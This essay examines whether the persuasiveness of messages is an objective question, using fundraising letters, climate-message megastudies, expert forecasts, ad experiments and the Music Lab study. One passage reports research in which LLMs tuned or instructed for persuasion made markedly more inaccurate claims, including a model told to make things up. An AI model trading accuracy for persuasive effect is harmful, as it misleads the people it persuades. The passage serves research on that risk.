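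When persuasion is measured matters because its effect wears off. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults discuss political issues with LLMs. Among participants contacted again a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. If one message moves people by 5 points and keeps 40 percent of its effect after a month, and another moves them by 3 points and keeps 80 percent, the first is the better choice for a campaigner who needs votes within days, but the second is more persuasive after a month, by 2.4 points to 2.

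### One pair of letters and two mailing lists

Suppose the charity tests its letters on past donors and on new people from a list it has bought. The first two rows of this table give the share of each group who send a gift within 30 days. The other rows combine these shares for two mailing lists.

| Audience | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|
| Past donors | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| New names | 0.4% | 0.7% |
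| Half past donors, half new names | 1.5% | 1.35% |
| 20% past donors, 80% new names | 0.84% | 0.96% |

The combined figures are weighted averages. On the second list, for example, A's response rate is 0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.84 percent. If each list has 10,000 names, A brings in 150 gifts to B's 135 on the first list, and 84 to B's 96 on the second.

One fundraiser, who has used only the half-and-half list, says that A is more persuasive. Her colleague, who has used only the other list, says B is. Both are right if they add "for the list I used". Their disagreement doesn't show that persuasiveness is a matter of opinion, because a past donor is as likely to respond to A on one list as on the other, and so is a new name.

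The two letters tie when past donors make up a third of the list. If p is the share of past donors, A is ahead when 2.6p + 0.4(1 − p) > 2.0p + 0.7(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 1/3. If a charity kept buying new names, that share could fall below a third, and B would then do better than A even though neither letter had changed. The charity would do best to send A to past donors and B to new names, which would bring gifts from 1.65 percent of the first list and 1.08 percent of the second.

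How much the audience matters varies. In an exploratory analysis combining their experiments on smoking and guns, Bai and colleagues found that the more strongly people identified as Democrats, the more the LLM messages shifted their views. The gap between the two ends of the party scale was about 5 points, larger than the average effect. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* found that telling people how much scientists agree worked better on audiences who had heard it less often and who had more mistaken beliefs, including people on the right. A ranking of messages may also hold across every relevant audience, in which case leaving the audience out does no harm, but the only way to know is to test the messages on more than one audience.

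### Ten climate messages and no extra donations

Changing the outcome measure can also reverse a verdict. The clearest evidence comes from climate communication, where researchers had published many messaging strategies but rarely compared them on equal terms. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) first tried to replicate findings about three highly cited strategies, with 3,216 participants, and found limited evidence that they persuade. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. A *megastudy* compares many treatments in one experiment, using the same outcome measures for all. In a *registered report*, a journal reviews and accepts the plan before the researchers collect the data, so they can't choose their outcome measures afterwards.

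Six of the ten messages significantly changed several of the attitudes the researchers had said in advance they would measure. The changes were between one and four percentage points, and the messages worked about as well on Republicans as on Democrats. Participants could also donate to a pro-environmental cause, but Voelkel and colleagues report that no message increased donations. They suggest that it is hard to influence costly behaviour with messages alone.

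According to a summary of the study on Fabio Giglietto's website, which is a secondary source, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the messages or to a control group, and the most effective message depended on the outcome measured. A message about scientific consensus raised belief in climate change the most, by about 3.1 points, but it lowered donations by about 4 points. A message that framed the issue in terms of purity raised concern the most, by 2.5 points, and one about preserving the American system raised intentions to act politically the most, by 3.7 points.

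If those figures are right, at least three of the ten messages could correctly be called the most persuasive, and a campaign that wanted donations would have done better to avoid one of those three. A teacher who wants pupils to believe that the climate is changing and a campaigner who needs to raise money judge the messages by different standards.

Persuasion can reasonably mean changing someone's mind, so a person can be fully persuaded and still not donate. In this sense, six messages persuaded people, and the donations measured something else. But then a charity shouldn't infer that a persuasive message will raise money, and fundraisers who ask for a persuasive letter usually mean one that will.

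Other experiments on climate messages also gave different verdicts for different outcomes:

- *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* compared 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer did most for belief. Writing a letter for a child to read in the future did most for policy support, and "doom and gloom" did most for willingness to share information online. None of the 11 got people to put more effort into a task that led to the planting of trees, and about half of them reduced it.
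- In the 27-country test, the consensus message substantially corrected people's misperceptions of what scientists think. It had a very small effect on their own beliefs and no direct effect on their support for public action.
- *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* found the opposite pattern. Viewers of a fictional climate video donated more than the control group but showed no more support for climate policy. The evidence is weak, because the overall test across all the messages fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.09).

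Researchers can combine several outcomes into one score, but somebody has to choose the weights, just as somebody has to set the price of a subscriber. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* reports that when climate sceptics read newspaper articles about climate change, their beliefs about its urgency moved by 0.23 standard deviations. An index that gave equal weight to beliefs, policy support, actions and donations moved by only 0.07.

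### Persuading and deserving to persuade

A letter that falsely claims the shelter will close on Friday could raise a great deal of money. It would be persuasive, but its readers would be wrong to believe it. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, set out the distinction that argument researchers commonly use. An argument is *effective* if it persuades its target audience. It is *cogent* if its premises are worth believing, are relevant to the conclusion and support it sufficiently. Argumentation is *reasonable* if it helps to resolve the disagreement in a way the audience can accept and deals adequately with counterarguments.

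Does a persuader have to choose between being sound and being effective? O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, looked for an answer in experiments that compared two versions of a message. He took practices that most theories of good argument recommend and collected the average effect of each, as a correlation with persuasion:

| Practice | Experiments | Correlation |
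|---|---|---|
| Stating the conclusion outright | 17 | .10 |
| Stating the conclusion in more detail | 18 | .10 |
| Naming the sources of evidence | 13 | .07 |
| Spelling out the supporting argument more fully | 18 | .14 |
| Refuting objections, compared with ignoring them | 42 | .08 |
| Mentioning objections without refuting them, compared with ignoring them | 65 | −.05 |

A correlation of .10 is small, what you would see if 55 percent of people who read the better version were persuaded and 45 percent of those who read the other. Still, the first five practices all helped. O'Keefe concludes that, for these basics, persuaders don't have to choose between arguing well and succeeding.

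The last row is more awkward than O'Keefe allows. He counts mentioning an objection without answering it as evading the duty to defend one's view. But some objections are fair and have no good answer, and an honest writer might think she ought to mention them anyway. Doing so seems to make her slightly less persuasive on average.

O'Keefe also notes that good arguments usually persuade more than bad ones, and that their advantage grows as readers think harder about the message. Persuaders thus have a reason to welcome scrutiny if their arguments are good and to discourage it if not. He adds that some dubious tactics may well succeed. His evidence also concerns the form of arguments rather than their truth. The letter about the shelter could state its conclusion outright, name a source and refute an objection, and it would still be false because the shelter is open on Saturday.

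Hackenburg and colleagues measured the accuracy of LLMs' claims as well as their persuasiveness. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 LLMs about political issues. The researchers used another LLM to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made, after checking a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. Instructing the models to supply plenty of facts and evidence was the most persuasive approach, moving opinion by 10.6 points compared with a control group. Simply instructing them to be as persuasive as possible moved it by 8.3 points.

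Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. In another test, the researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would be most persuasive, and had the system pick the top-scoring reply from at least a dozen. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points.

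Hackenburg and colleagues find some evidence that making false claims does not itself make a model more persuasive. When they told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The amount of information seems to be what persuades people, and models that produce more of it also make more mistakes. In the conditions that the researchers estimate to be most persuasive, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation. Six or seven of these, or nearly 30 percent, were inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation.

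A system tuned only for persuasion may become less accurate without anyone intending it. A measure of persuasion won't reveal this, so accuracy needs a separate check. The same caution applies to contests between persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. A champion could lose such a contest even if she had the better argument, because the result measures only the effect on that audience.

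### Whether the quality of arguments is unavoidably subjective

Romberg and colleagues call the properties that make an argument good "unavoidably subjective". In their view, several assessments of the same argument can be valid, and there is no unequivocal right answer for a computer to learn. They think effectiveness is, if anything, more subjective than reasonableness.

They support this partly with ratings of 304 arguments from online debates. Experts, students new to the task, and workers on a crowdsourcing platform rated the arguments. Romberg and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For overall quality, alpha was .44 among the experts, .23 among the students, .14 among the crowd workers, and .12 for all three groups pooled. The experts had developed the list of qualities they were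 rating, so unfamiliarity with it is unlikely to explain their disagreements.

They recommend that researchers stop averaging away the disagreement and instead keep each person's rating, record who that person is, and build systems that predict how different people will judge an argument. Few researchers now provide the data for this. Of the 103 collections of rated arguments that Romberg and colleagues reviewed, 24 included individual ratings, and 45 gave no information about the raters. In five, the researchers had chosen raters to balance or represent some group.

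This is good advice even for someone who thinks effectiveness is entirely a matter of fact, because an average rating can hide differences between groups, just as the charity's averages hid the difference between how past donors and new names respond. If conservatives find an argument convincing and liberals don't, a rating of "convincing: 2 out of 3" may not describe anyone's reaction.

The advice doesn't show that there is no right answer about effectiveness. Once someone names the audience, the outcome and the time, an experiment can estimate how far an argument moves people, and a rater who expected something else was wrong. Different people responding differently is then part of the answer. One of the collections that Romberg and colleagues praise works in this way, by recording how people's views changed after they read an argument. Most ratings of quality record something else. According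 to Jin, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-persona Framework for Argument Quality Assessment*, the annotators of two large collections said whether they would recommend an argument to others. A person can recommend an argument that would persuade no one, or decline to recommend one that has just changed her mind. (Whether people can tell which messages will persuade is a separate problem.)

Disagreement also isn't enough to show that the other qualities are subjective. Romberg and colleagues acknowledge that raters also disagree because of mistakes or ambiguous text, and that they did not measure how much each cause contributed. They think the low agreement among the experts clearly indicates a good deal of subjectivity, but it might also indicate that the experts' definitions were vague. For example, "enough support to make the conclusion rational" doesn't specify how much support is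 enough, so a strict rater and a lenient one could give different scores while agreeing about everything the argument had established.

Judging an argument would be less subjective if people said what they wanted it for. If the goal is for readers to end up with true beliefs, it is a factual question whether the premises are true and whether arguments of this kind usually lead to true conclusions. If the goal is to settle a dispute between neighbours, it is a factual question whether the argument brings them closer together. Researchers could even measure whether an argument is "acceptable to the target audience", which is part of the definition of reasonableness.

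Romberg and colleagues are more convincing about the questions that remain once a goal is named, such as how strict to be about evidence when a mistake would do serious harm, or how much persuasive power to give up for a more candid letter. Another is whether a photograph of a crying child is an appropriate way to ask for money, if "appropriate" means more than that readers won't object. People with different values may answer these questions differently without having made a mistake that an experiment could correct. When a rater gives an argument 2 out of 3 for "overall quality", her score combines her answers to such questions with her beliefs about what is true and what will persuade. A colleague who gives it 3 may disagree with her about any of these, and the scores won't show which.

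## Why an objective question can be hard to answer in advance

Naming one goal, one audience and one date removes most of the ambiguity from a score, but it doesn't make people good at guessing the answer. The fundraising managers knew what "draw more donors" meant, and most of them still picked the wrong letter. People often take failures like this to show that the question was subjective all along. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

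1. Experts can't tell in advance which output will work better.
2. If there were a fact about which output works better, experts could tell.
3. So there is no such fact, and "better" is a matter of opinion.

Experts often can't tell in advance which of two outputs will do better, but the question can still have an objective answer. A doctor can't tell by looking at two healthy strangers which of them has higher cholesterol. A hundred doctors might split evenly or agree on the wrong person. A blood test would still give an answer, because cholesterol doesn't depend on how a person looks. Similarly, how 10,000 readers respond to a letter may depend mostly on things an expert can't see on the page.

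"A and B work equally well" is also a claim that an experiment could refute, though it is a more reasonable conclusion to draw when experts can't find a difference. The fundraisers who expected thank-you calls to raise donor retention were wrong because the calls made no difference.

### Predictions that barely beat chance

Political campaigns pay consultants a great deal for advice about which messages work. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested how well practitioners could predict this, using 172 messages about 21 political issues. According to the Yale University press release *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), campaigners had already used these messages, for example in voter guides and on politicians' social media accounts. One message in favour of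 legalising marijuana cited a poll in which 66 percent of Americans supported legalisation.

The researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read either messages on three issues or no messages, then asked their opinions on those issues. From the 67,215 answers, they estimated how much each message changed people's opinions. They also asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the effects. Ninety-one percent of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages.

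Both groups did barely better than chance. The public expected messages to have larger effects than they had, and once Broockman and colleagues allowed for that, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. Neither long experience nor expertise in the issue helped. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford summarises an interview with Broockman and reports that the practitioners also disagreed with one another. So they weren't all relying on the same mistaken theory, as the fundraising managers may have been. Someone who heard them argue about two messages might easily have thought that the question had no answer, even though the researchers were measuring it.

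Other experts have done no better. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) analysed five studies in which 640 professional behavioural scientists predicted the results of experiments. The scientists consistently did no better than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect", and often did worse. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* (Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues) found that PhD students, academics and policy practitioners were similarly poor at predicting the results of a field trial.

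Even members of an audience can mispredict how it will react. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, climate sceptics expected newspaper articles about climate change to make other sceptics more sceptical. In the experiment that followed, with 1,000 sceptics, the articles made them more concerned. Climate advocates, who expected no change, were also wrong, but by less.

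Some predictions are better than others, though. Dimant, Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, asked 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople to forecast the results of an American experiment on seven messages that encouraged people to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. The forecasters also predicted how Democrats and Republicans who read only a baseline message would feel about masks, and how many of them would pledge to wear one. The average forecast had a correlation of .82 with the results across these eight quantities, but −.03 across the 56 effects of the seven messages.

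The forecasters therefore knew a good deal about the audience but almost nothing about what would change it. This was partly because there was little to predict, since the experiment found no evidence that any of the seven messages beat the baseline. But the same problem could easily arise at a charity, where an experienced fundraiser may know that about 2 percent of past donors answer an appeal in November and mistake this for knowing which appeal they will answer.

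Different experts can also be good at different parts of the task. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive*, which compared forecasts of attempts to improve political attitudes, found that practitioners were better at identifying the interventions that worked best, and academics those that worked worst. So experts can predict some things about persuasion, but the question is objective even where they can't predict the answer.

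### Evidence that some advertisements are better when nobody can say which

If the messages in these studies all had the same effect, it would be understandable that experts failed to rank them. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) had enough data to investigate this in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. They analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns, all Democratic or left-leaning, had commissioned from the company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 video ads and more than 500,000 people. In each experiment, some people watched one of the campaign's ads and others watched a public service announcement on a subject like texting while driving. Then everyone rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

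Three members of the research team work for Swayable, which has an interest in showing that testing ads is worthwhile. But the team analysed every Swayable experiment of the relevant kind, so neither the campaigns nor the company could leave out disappointing results.

An experiment estimates an ad's true effect with some chance error, so estimates for different ads would differ even if the ads were equally good. Statisticians know roughly how much they would differ, because chance error depends on the number of people in the experiment. If the estimates vary by more than that, the ads themselves must differ. Suppose the estimates have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2 points and chance alone would produce 1.6. Because the squares of standard deviations add up, the true effects have a standard deviation of √(2² − 1.6²), or 1.2 points.

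Hewitt and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method. "Downballot" in their results means races for offices below the presidency:

| Elections | People per ad | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 479 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 2020 downballot | 348 | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020 presidential | 717 | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

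On average, the spread was about half the size of the effect, so ads were commonly 50 percent more or less persuasive than average. The evidence that ads really differed was strong for 2018 and for the presidential ads, and borderline for the 2020 downballot ads (p = 0.054).

This is a counterexample to the argument from experts' ignorance. There is good evidence that some of the presidential ads were better than others, though the evidence about any particular pair may be too weak to rank them. We can know that a fact exists even when neither experts nor an experiment has established what it is.

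Finding the answer can also be worth a lot of money. Hewitt and colleagues simulated Senate campaigns with media budgets of $500,000 to $5 million, assuming that an ad costs $15,000 to make and $2.50 per person to test. If ads differed as much as the ones they had studied, a campaign would win the most votes by spending 10 to 13 percent of its budget on making and testing alternatives, but if ads barely differed, it should spend nothing on this. The simulation assumes that the differences measured in a survey shrink proportionally when the ads run on television, which may be wrong. Still, a campaign would have no reason to pay for such tests if an ad's persuasiveness were only a matter of opinion.

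### Small differences and noisy measurements

The standard deviation of 0.3 points also helps explain why experts fail. A consultant who watches two ads with a focus group of ten voters cannot tell that one ad would persuade three more people per thousand.

The charity has the same problem. Suppose it posts letter A to 10,000 randomly chosen people and letter B to another 10,000, and receives 230 gifts from A and 200 from B. The response rates are 2.3 and 2.0 percent, a difference of 0.3 points. To see how far chance could have affected this, we need the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the chance error:

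√(0.023 × 0.977 / 10,000 + 0.020 × 0.980 / 10,000) ≈ 0.00205, or 0.205 points

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 0.4 points, so it runs from about −0.1 to 0.7. The result is compatible with A being a good deal better than B or slightly worse.

Now suppose that the true response rates are 2.3 and 2.0 percent, and the charity wants an 80 percent chance of getting a statistically significant result, meaning an interval that excludes zero. The number of readers it needs for each letter is

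n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.023 × 0.977 + 0.020 × 0.980] / 0.003² ≈ 36,600.

The 1.96 comes from the 95 percent interval, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The charity would have to post about 73,000 letters. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, the charity would need roughly four times as many to detect a difference half as large. If it sent each letter to 10,000 readers, it would get a significant result less than a third of the time, even though A is better.

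The interval from −0.1 to 0.7 includes zero but also differences between the letters that would matter a lot, so the charity would be wrong to conclude that there is "no difference". If both letters cost the same to post and the charity has no other evidence, it should send A to everyone else on the list, because it only needs to think that A is more likely than not to be better.

Noise also makes experts look worse than they are. Researchers grade a prediction by comparing it with the result of an experiment, which may have ranked the messages wrongly. Suppose one message is truly 2 points more persuasive than another, but the standard error of the measured difference is 4 points. The experiment will then rank them wrongly about 31 percent of the time, so a forecaster who always named the better message would score only about 69 percent on pairs like this. Broockman and colleagues had about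 390 answers for each message on average, including those of people who read no message, so some of the predictions that looked wrong were probably right. But noise would affect the public's scores too, and the public did about as well as the practitioners, so noise doesn't support the practitioners' claim to special insight.

### Changed conditions and poor feedback

People who design messages usually rely on general rules, such as that attacks work better than praise or that an ad should tell voters something new. Hewitt and colleagues took such rules from academic research and conversations with campaigners, and had assistants code the ads for tone, messenger, emotion, use of facts and other features. They then tested whether each feature predicted an ad's effect in the different sets of elections. They found one consistent result out of 39 opportunities. In both sets of elections in 2020,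 "pushier" ads did more to make people like the candidate, but this did not hold for voting intentions. Features that predicted success in the 2018 downballot races did not predict it in the 2020 ones.

Campaigns, not the experimenters, chose which ads had these features, so a pushy ad may differ from a gentle one in many other ways. But Hewitt and colleagues also have a plausible explanation for why the rules would fail. Voters interpret an ad in light of everything else they have heard, so the value of praising a candidate's experience may depend on whether her opponent has just attacked it. An accurate account of what worked in 2018 may therefore have been of little use two years later.

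It can be difficult to tell a change in conditions from noise. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a series of American studies from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, found some evidence that a message appealing to reciprocity made people more willing to follow public health guidance. When the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions, the effect was gone. They suggest that the first result may have been a false positive, in which case the message was never better than the standard one, or that people's views of the pandemic may have hardened in the meantime, in which case it was better only at first. Whether the message was better on the earlier date is a factual question, but nobody can go back to collect more data from then.

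Practitioners might overcome some of these difficulties if they regularly found out how good their guesses were. A weather forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow will know tomorrow whether she was right. A fundraiser who chooses A over B sees how much A raises, but not how much B would have raised. If A brings in £3,000, she may conclude that she chose well even if B would have brought in £4,000. A campaign consultant whose candidate wins can believe that every ad helped, including any that lost votes.

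Pessimistic predictions can prevent the feedback that would correct them. The climate advocates expected articles to have no effect on sceptics. People who expect this have little reason to send sceptics any articles, so they will never see the sceptics' concern rise.

Poor feedback probably isn't the whole explanation. Broockman and colleagues found that differences in practitioners' experience and sources of information did not meaningfully explain who predicted well. *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?*, a blog post by Grow Progress, a company with a commercial interest in message testing, reports that 53 percent of the practitioners in that study said they often used rigorous testing, so about half had some feedback of the right kind. But even regular feedback can be of limited use, because a campaign that tests each ad on 500 people will often get the ranking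 wrong, and what it learns about this year's ads may not apply to next year's.

### Asking readers how persuasive a message is

A charity that can't afford an experiment with 73,000 letters might show both letters to a few hundred people and ask which is more persuasive. This measures *perceived persuasiveness*, or how persuasive people say a message is, rather than how much it persuades them. Health campaigns often choose their advertisements this way. The ratings are a *proxy*, an easily measured substitute for the goal.

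O'Keefe, who collected the experiments on argument practices described earlier, later reviewed 151 comparisons in which researchers had both rated two messages and measured their effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58 percent of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies that allowed a fuller ranking, the average correlation between messages' ranks for perceived and actual persuasiveness was −.05. Some of these studies no doubt ranked similar messages wrongly by chance, which would pull both figures towards what guessing would produce. But a charity that uses ratings to choose a letter needs some positive evidence that they work.

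*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007), a meta-analysis of 40 results, found a correlation of .41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes after seeing it. It concluded that such ratings are useful for designing campaigns.

This is a correlation across *people*, but the charity wants to compare *letters*. An invented example shows how different the two can be. Six readers each receive one letter, rate its persuasiveness out of 10, and report how much their support for the shelter has risen.

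| Reader | Letter | Rating | Rise in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | 4 | 2 |
| Bilal | A | 6 | 4 |
| Carys | A | 8 | 6 |
| Dev | B | 3 | 3 |
| Ella | B | 5 | 5 |
| Femi | B | 7 | 7 |

Readers who gave higher ratings generally changed their minds more, with a correlation of .83 across all six readers. But letter A has the higher average rating, 6 to 5, while letter B raised support more, 5 to 4. Anyone who used the ratings to choose between the letters would choose the less persuasive one. Adding the same amount to every rating of A would increase its lead in ratings without changing the correlation among A's readers.

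Ratings and donations can be positively correlated across people even if neither letter persuades anybody. Someone who was already thinking of giving to a shelter is likely to find an appeal for shelters convincing and to give. Someone who dislikes charities will probably call the same letter feeble and keep her money. Their ratings then reflect their existing attitudes more than the quality of the letter.

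Before the main experiments in the COVID-19 studies, people rated several short messages as significantly more persuasive than a standard public health message. The researchers then randomly assigned people to read one of four messages, the standard message, or no message. All four did better than no message in one study, but across three studies none consistently beat the standard message. People were apparently responding to the reminder of the virus, and the wording that raters had found more persuasive added no reliable benefit.

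Some proxies can still be useful. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared effects within 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message, and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A charity might therefore learn something about gifts by randomly assigning people to read A or B and measuring how much they then intend to give. This measures an effect of the letter on its readers, rather than their beliefs about what affects people. But it is still a proxy and could mislead the charity, since the climate messages changed attitudes without raising donations.

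### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Readers of a plan are like readers of a letter, but they may wait much longer to learn whether they were right. Si, Hashimoto and Yang studied this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), using ideas for natural language processing research from human experts and a large language model. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had judged the model's ideas more novel than the humans'.

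The researchers recruited 43 experts and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's ideas lost their original lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

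Both sets of scores are expert ratings, so the second isn't a direct measurement of success, and forty-three projects is a small sample. But the second reviewers could see the experimental results, which the first reviewers couldn't have known. If an idea's goal is to produce a method that works better than existing ones, the reviewers of the proposal were guessing whether the method would do so, and finding out took another 100 hours of work. Their guesses may have been sensible given the information they had.

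### When success depends on luck

In the cases so far, a sufficiently well-informed expert might have predicted the results. Sometimes it seems doubtful that anyone could, because the same output can succeed one time and fail another when people use it under the same conditions.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) demonstrated this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, usually known as the Music Lab experiment. They set up a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them, and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned each visitor either to a group that saw only the names of the songs and bands, or to one of eight "worlds" that also showed how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads.

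The researchers measured each song's quality, meaning its appeal to people who choose independently, by its downloads in the group without this information. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly in the eight worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th out of 48 for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for quality had only about a 50 percent chance of finishing in the top five of a given world.

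This happened because people copied one another. If a few early visitors to a world happened to download "Lockdown", later visitors saw that it was popular and were more likely to try it, which made it look more popular still. In a second experiment, the researchers strengthened this influence by listing the songs in order of downloads. The gap between popular and unpopular songs widened, and success became even harder to predict from one world to the next.

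A record producer predicting whether "Lockdown" will be a hit could know everything about the song and listeners' tastes, and still not know which of the eight worlds he was in. He would naturally say that there is no right answer. For the question "how many downloads will it get?" he has a point, at least until the downloads come in, because the song and the conditions together don't determine the number.

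But "better" here means more *likely* to lead to success. The question of which output is better in that sense has a right answer, and the eight worlds help us estimate it. If songs reached the top five at random, each would have a 5 in 48 chance, or about 10 percent. The highest-quality songs had about five times that chance. A producer who wants a hit would do better to choose one of them, even though it would miss the top five half the time.

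### The likelier winner and the actual winner

The question "which output was more likely to succeed?" is therefore different from "which output did succeed?" People tend to confuse the two once they know the result. If a publisher rejects a novel that becomes a bestseller elsewhere, people will say she misjudged it. She may have, but perhaps the novel had a 3 percent chance of selling well, the one she accepted instead had a 10 percent chance, and she was unlucky.

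Suppose again that the charity's letter A has a true response rate of 2.3 percent and letter B has one of 2.0 percent, but the charity can send each letter to only 1,000 people. It should expect about 23 gifts from A and 20 from B. By chance, B will bring in more gifts than A about 29 percent of the time, and the two will tie about 5 percent of the time. If the charity sent each letter to 10,000 people, B would still bring in more gifts about 7 percent of the time.

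If B wins the smaller test, it is still true that A was more likely to win. So a fundraiser who recommended A gave good advice, and a colleague who recommended B because he liked its typeface gave bad advice, even though his choice raised more. If they both keep choosing letters for long enough, she will probably raise more than he does, which would be evidence that her judgement is better and that he was lucky the first time.

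A single result is still evidence about which letter is better. Suppose the charity starts out thinking it equally likely that A's rate is 2.3 percent and B's is 2.0 percent, or the reverse. It then tests each letter on 1,000 readers, and B gets more gifts. This would happen about 65 percent of the time if B were the better letter and 29 percent of the time if A were, so the charity should now put the probability that B is better at 65 / (65 + 29), or about 69 percent. If B had won with 10,000 readers each, the probability would be about 93 percent. It is overconfident to treat the winner of a small test as proven, or to dismiss the result as luck.

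For outputs that people use only once, such as a plan for a company merger, there may never be enough results to separate the quality of the output from luck. If the merger fails, that is some evidence that the plan was bad, but a good plan can also fail through bad luck. We can look at whether similar plans have succeeded and at why this one failed. The failure is stronger evidence of a bad plan if the planners forgot about competition law than if an earthquake destroyed the main factory.

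### Facts that nobody will ever check

Someone might accept all this and still object that it makes no difference if nobody could ever find out which letter was better. Two fundraisers who disagreed would only be exchanging opinions, and calling the question objective would merely give those opinions false authority.

There are certainly such facts. If A's response rate were 2.01 percent and B's 2.00, the formula above implies that a charity would need about 31 million readers for each letter to detect the difference reliably. Few charities could reach that many. The objector is right that it would be silly for the fundraisers to spend an afternoon arguing about the difference, but that is because one extra gift in every 10,000 letters hardly matters. If one letter raised ten times as much as the other, the charity would find out quickly.

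Large differences can also be impossible to check, for instance once the charity has posted A to its whole list and thrown B away. But evidence can still support or weaken the fundraisers' opinions about how much B would have raised, which makes those opinions unlike a preference for one of the letters. If they discover that B had the wrong bank details printed on it, they have a strong reason to think that it would have raised less. A fundraiser who still felt that B would have raised more would be ignoring evidence. The bank details would be irrelevant if she had only said that she preferred B's style.

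Whether anyone can check a fact also depends on circumstances unrelated to the letters, such as the number of donors. A charity with 20,000 donors can't reliably detect a difference of 0.3 points between A and B in one mailing, while a charity with 200,000 similar donors can. The question is presumably a matter of fact for both charities, since it would be odd if a longer mailing list turned a matter of opinion into a matter of fact.

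The objection is stronger for one-time plans, whose probability of success is less clear. Two directors who agree on all the evidence about a merger might put its chances of success at 60 and 50 percent without either being mistaken, though both could be wrong about whether it will save money.

The objector is also right to be suspicious of authority. A consultant who says, "It's an objective fact that this ad will persuade more people," may be right that the question is objective but have no good evidence for the answer. The practitioners in Broockman and colleagues' study were experienced, but their experience would have been a poor reason to believe their predictions. When someone claims to know which output will work better, we should ask how often their past predictions have come true and how that was measured.

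## Judgements of taste

Suppose the charity has tested its letters on enough people to be confident that A raises more money. Nora, one of its editors, accepts this but still says B is more beautifully written. She read both letters, and B gave her a pleasure that A didn't. She isn't predicting anything, so we can't judge her claim by how often her past predictions have come true.

If she would take this back on learning that readers found B hard to follow, she was talking at least partly about clarity. But if no test of the letters' effects would change her mind, she was making a *judgement of taste*, a judgement that something is beautiful, funny or delicious, based on a person's own response to it.

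### Disagreement without a mistake

Nora's colleague Tom reads both letters just as carefully and says that B is not more beautiful than A. *Faultless Disagreement* (Kölbel, 2004) defines a *faultless disagreement* as one where one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. In Kölbel's example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity thinks Picasso is better. Both know the two artists' work well and have thought about it, and there may be no reason for either to change her mind.

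Kölbel doesn't claim that every disagreement about taste is like this. Someone who thinks Grace Kelly was prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling, but has forgotten what Zetterling looked like, may look at a photograph and find out that he was wrong.

According to Wright (2021), in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement*, people in a faultless disagreement must avoid two kinds of fault, which are forming a belief in a bad way and believing something untrue. Nora and Tom can avoid the first by reading carefully. Avoiding the second looks impossible, because of a short proof that Kölbel sets out:

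1. Nora believes that B is more beautiful than A, and Tom believes that it is not.
2. If B is more beautiful, what Tom believes is not true.
3. If B is not more beautiful, what Nora believes is not true.
4. It is a mistake to believe something that is not true.
5. So either Nora or Tom has made a mistake.

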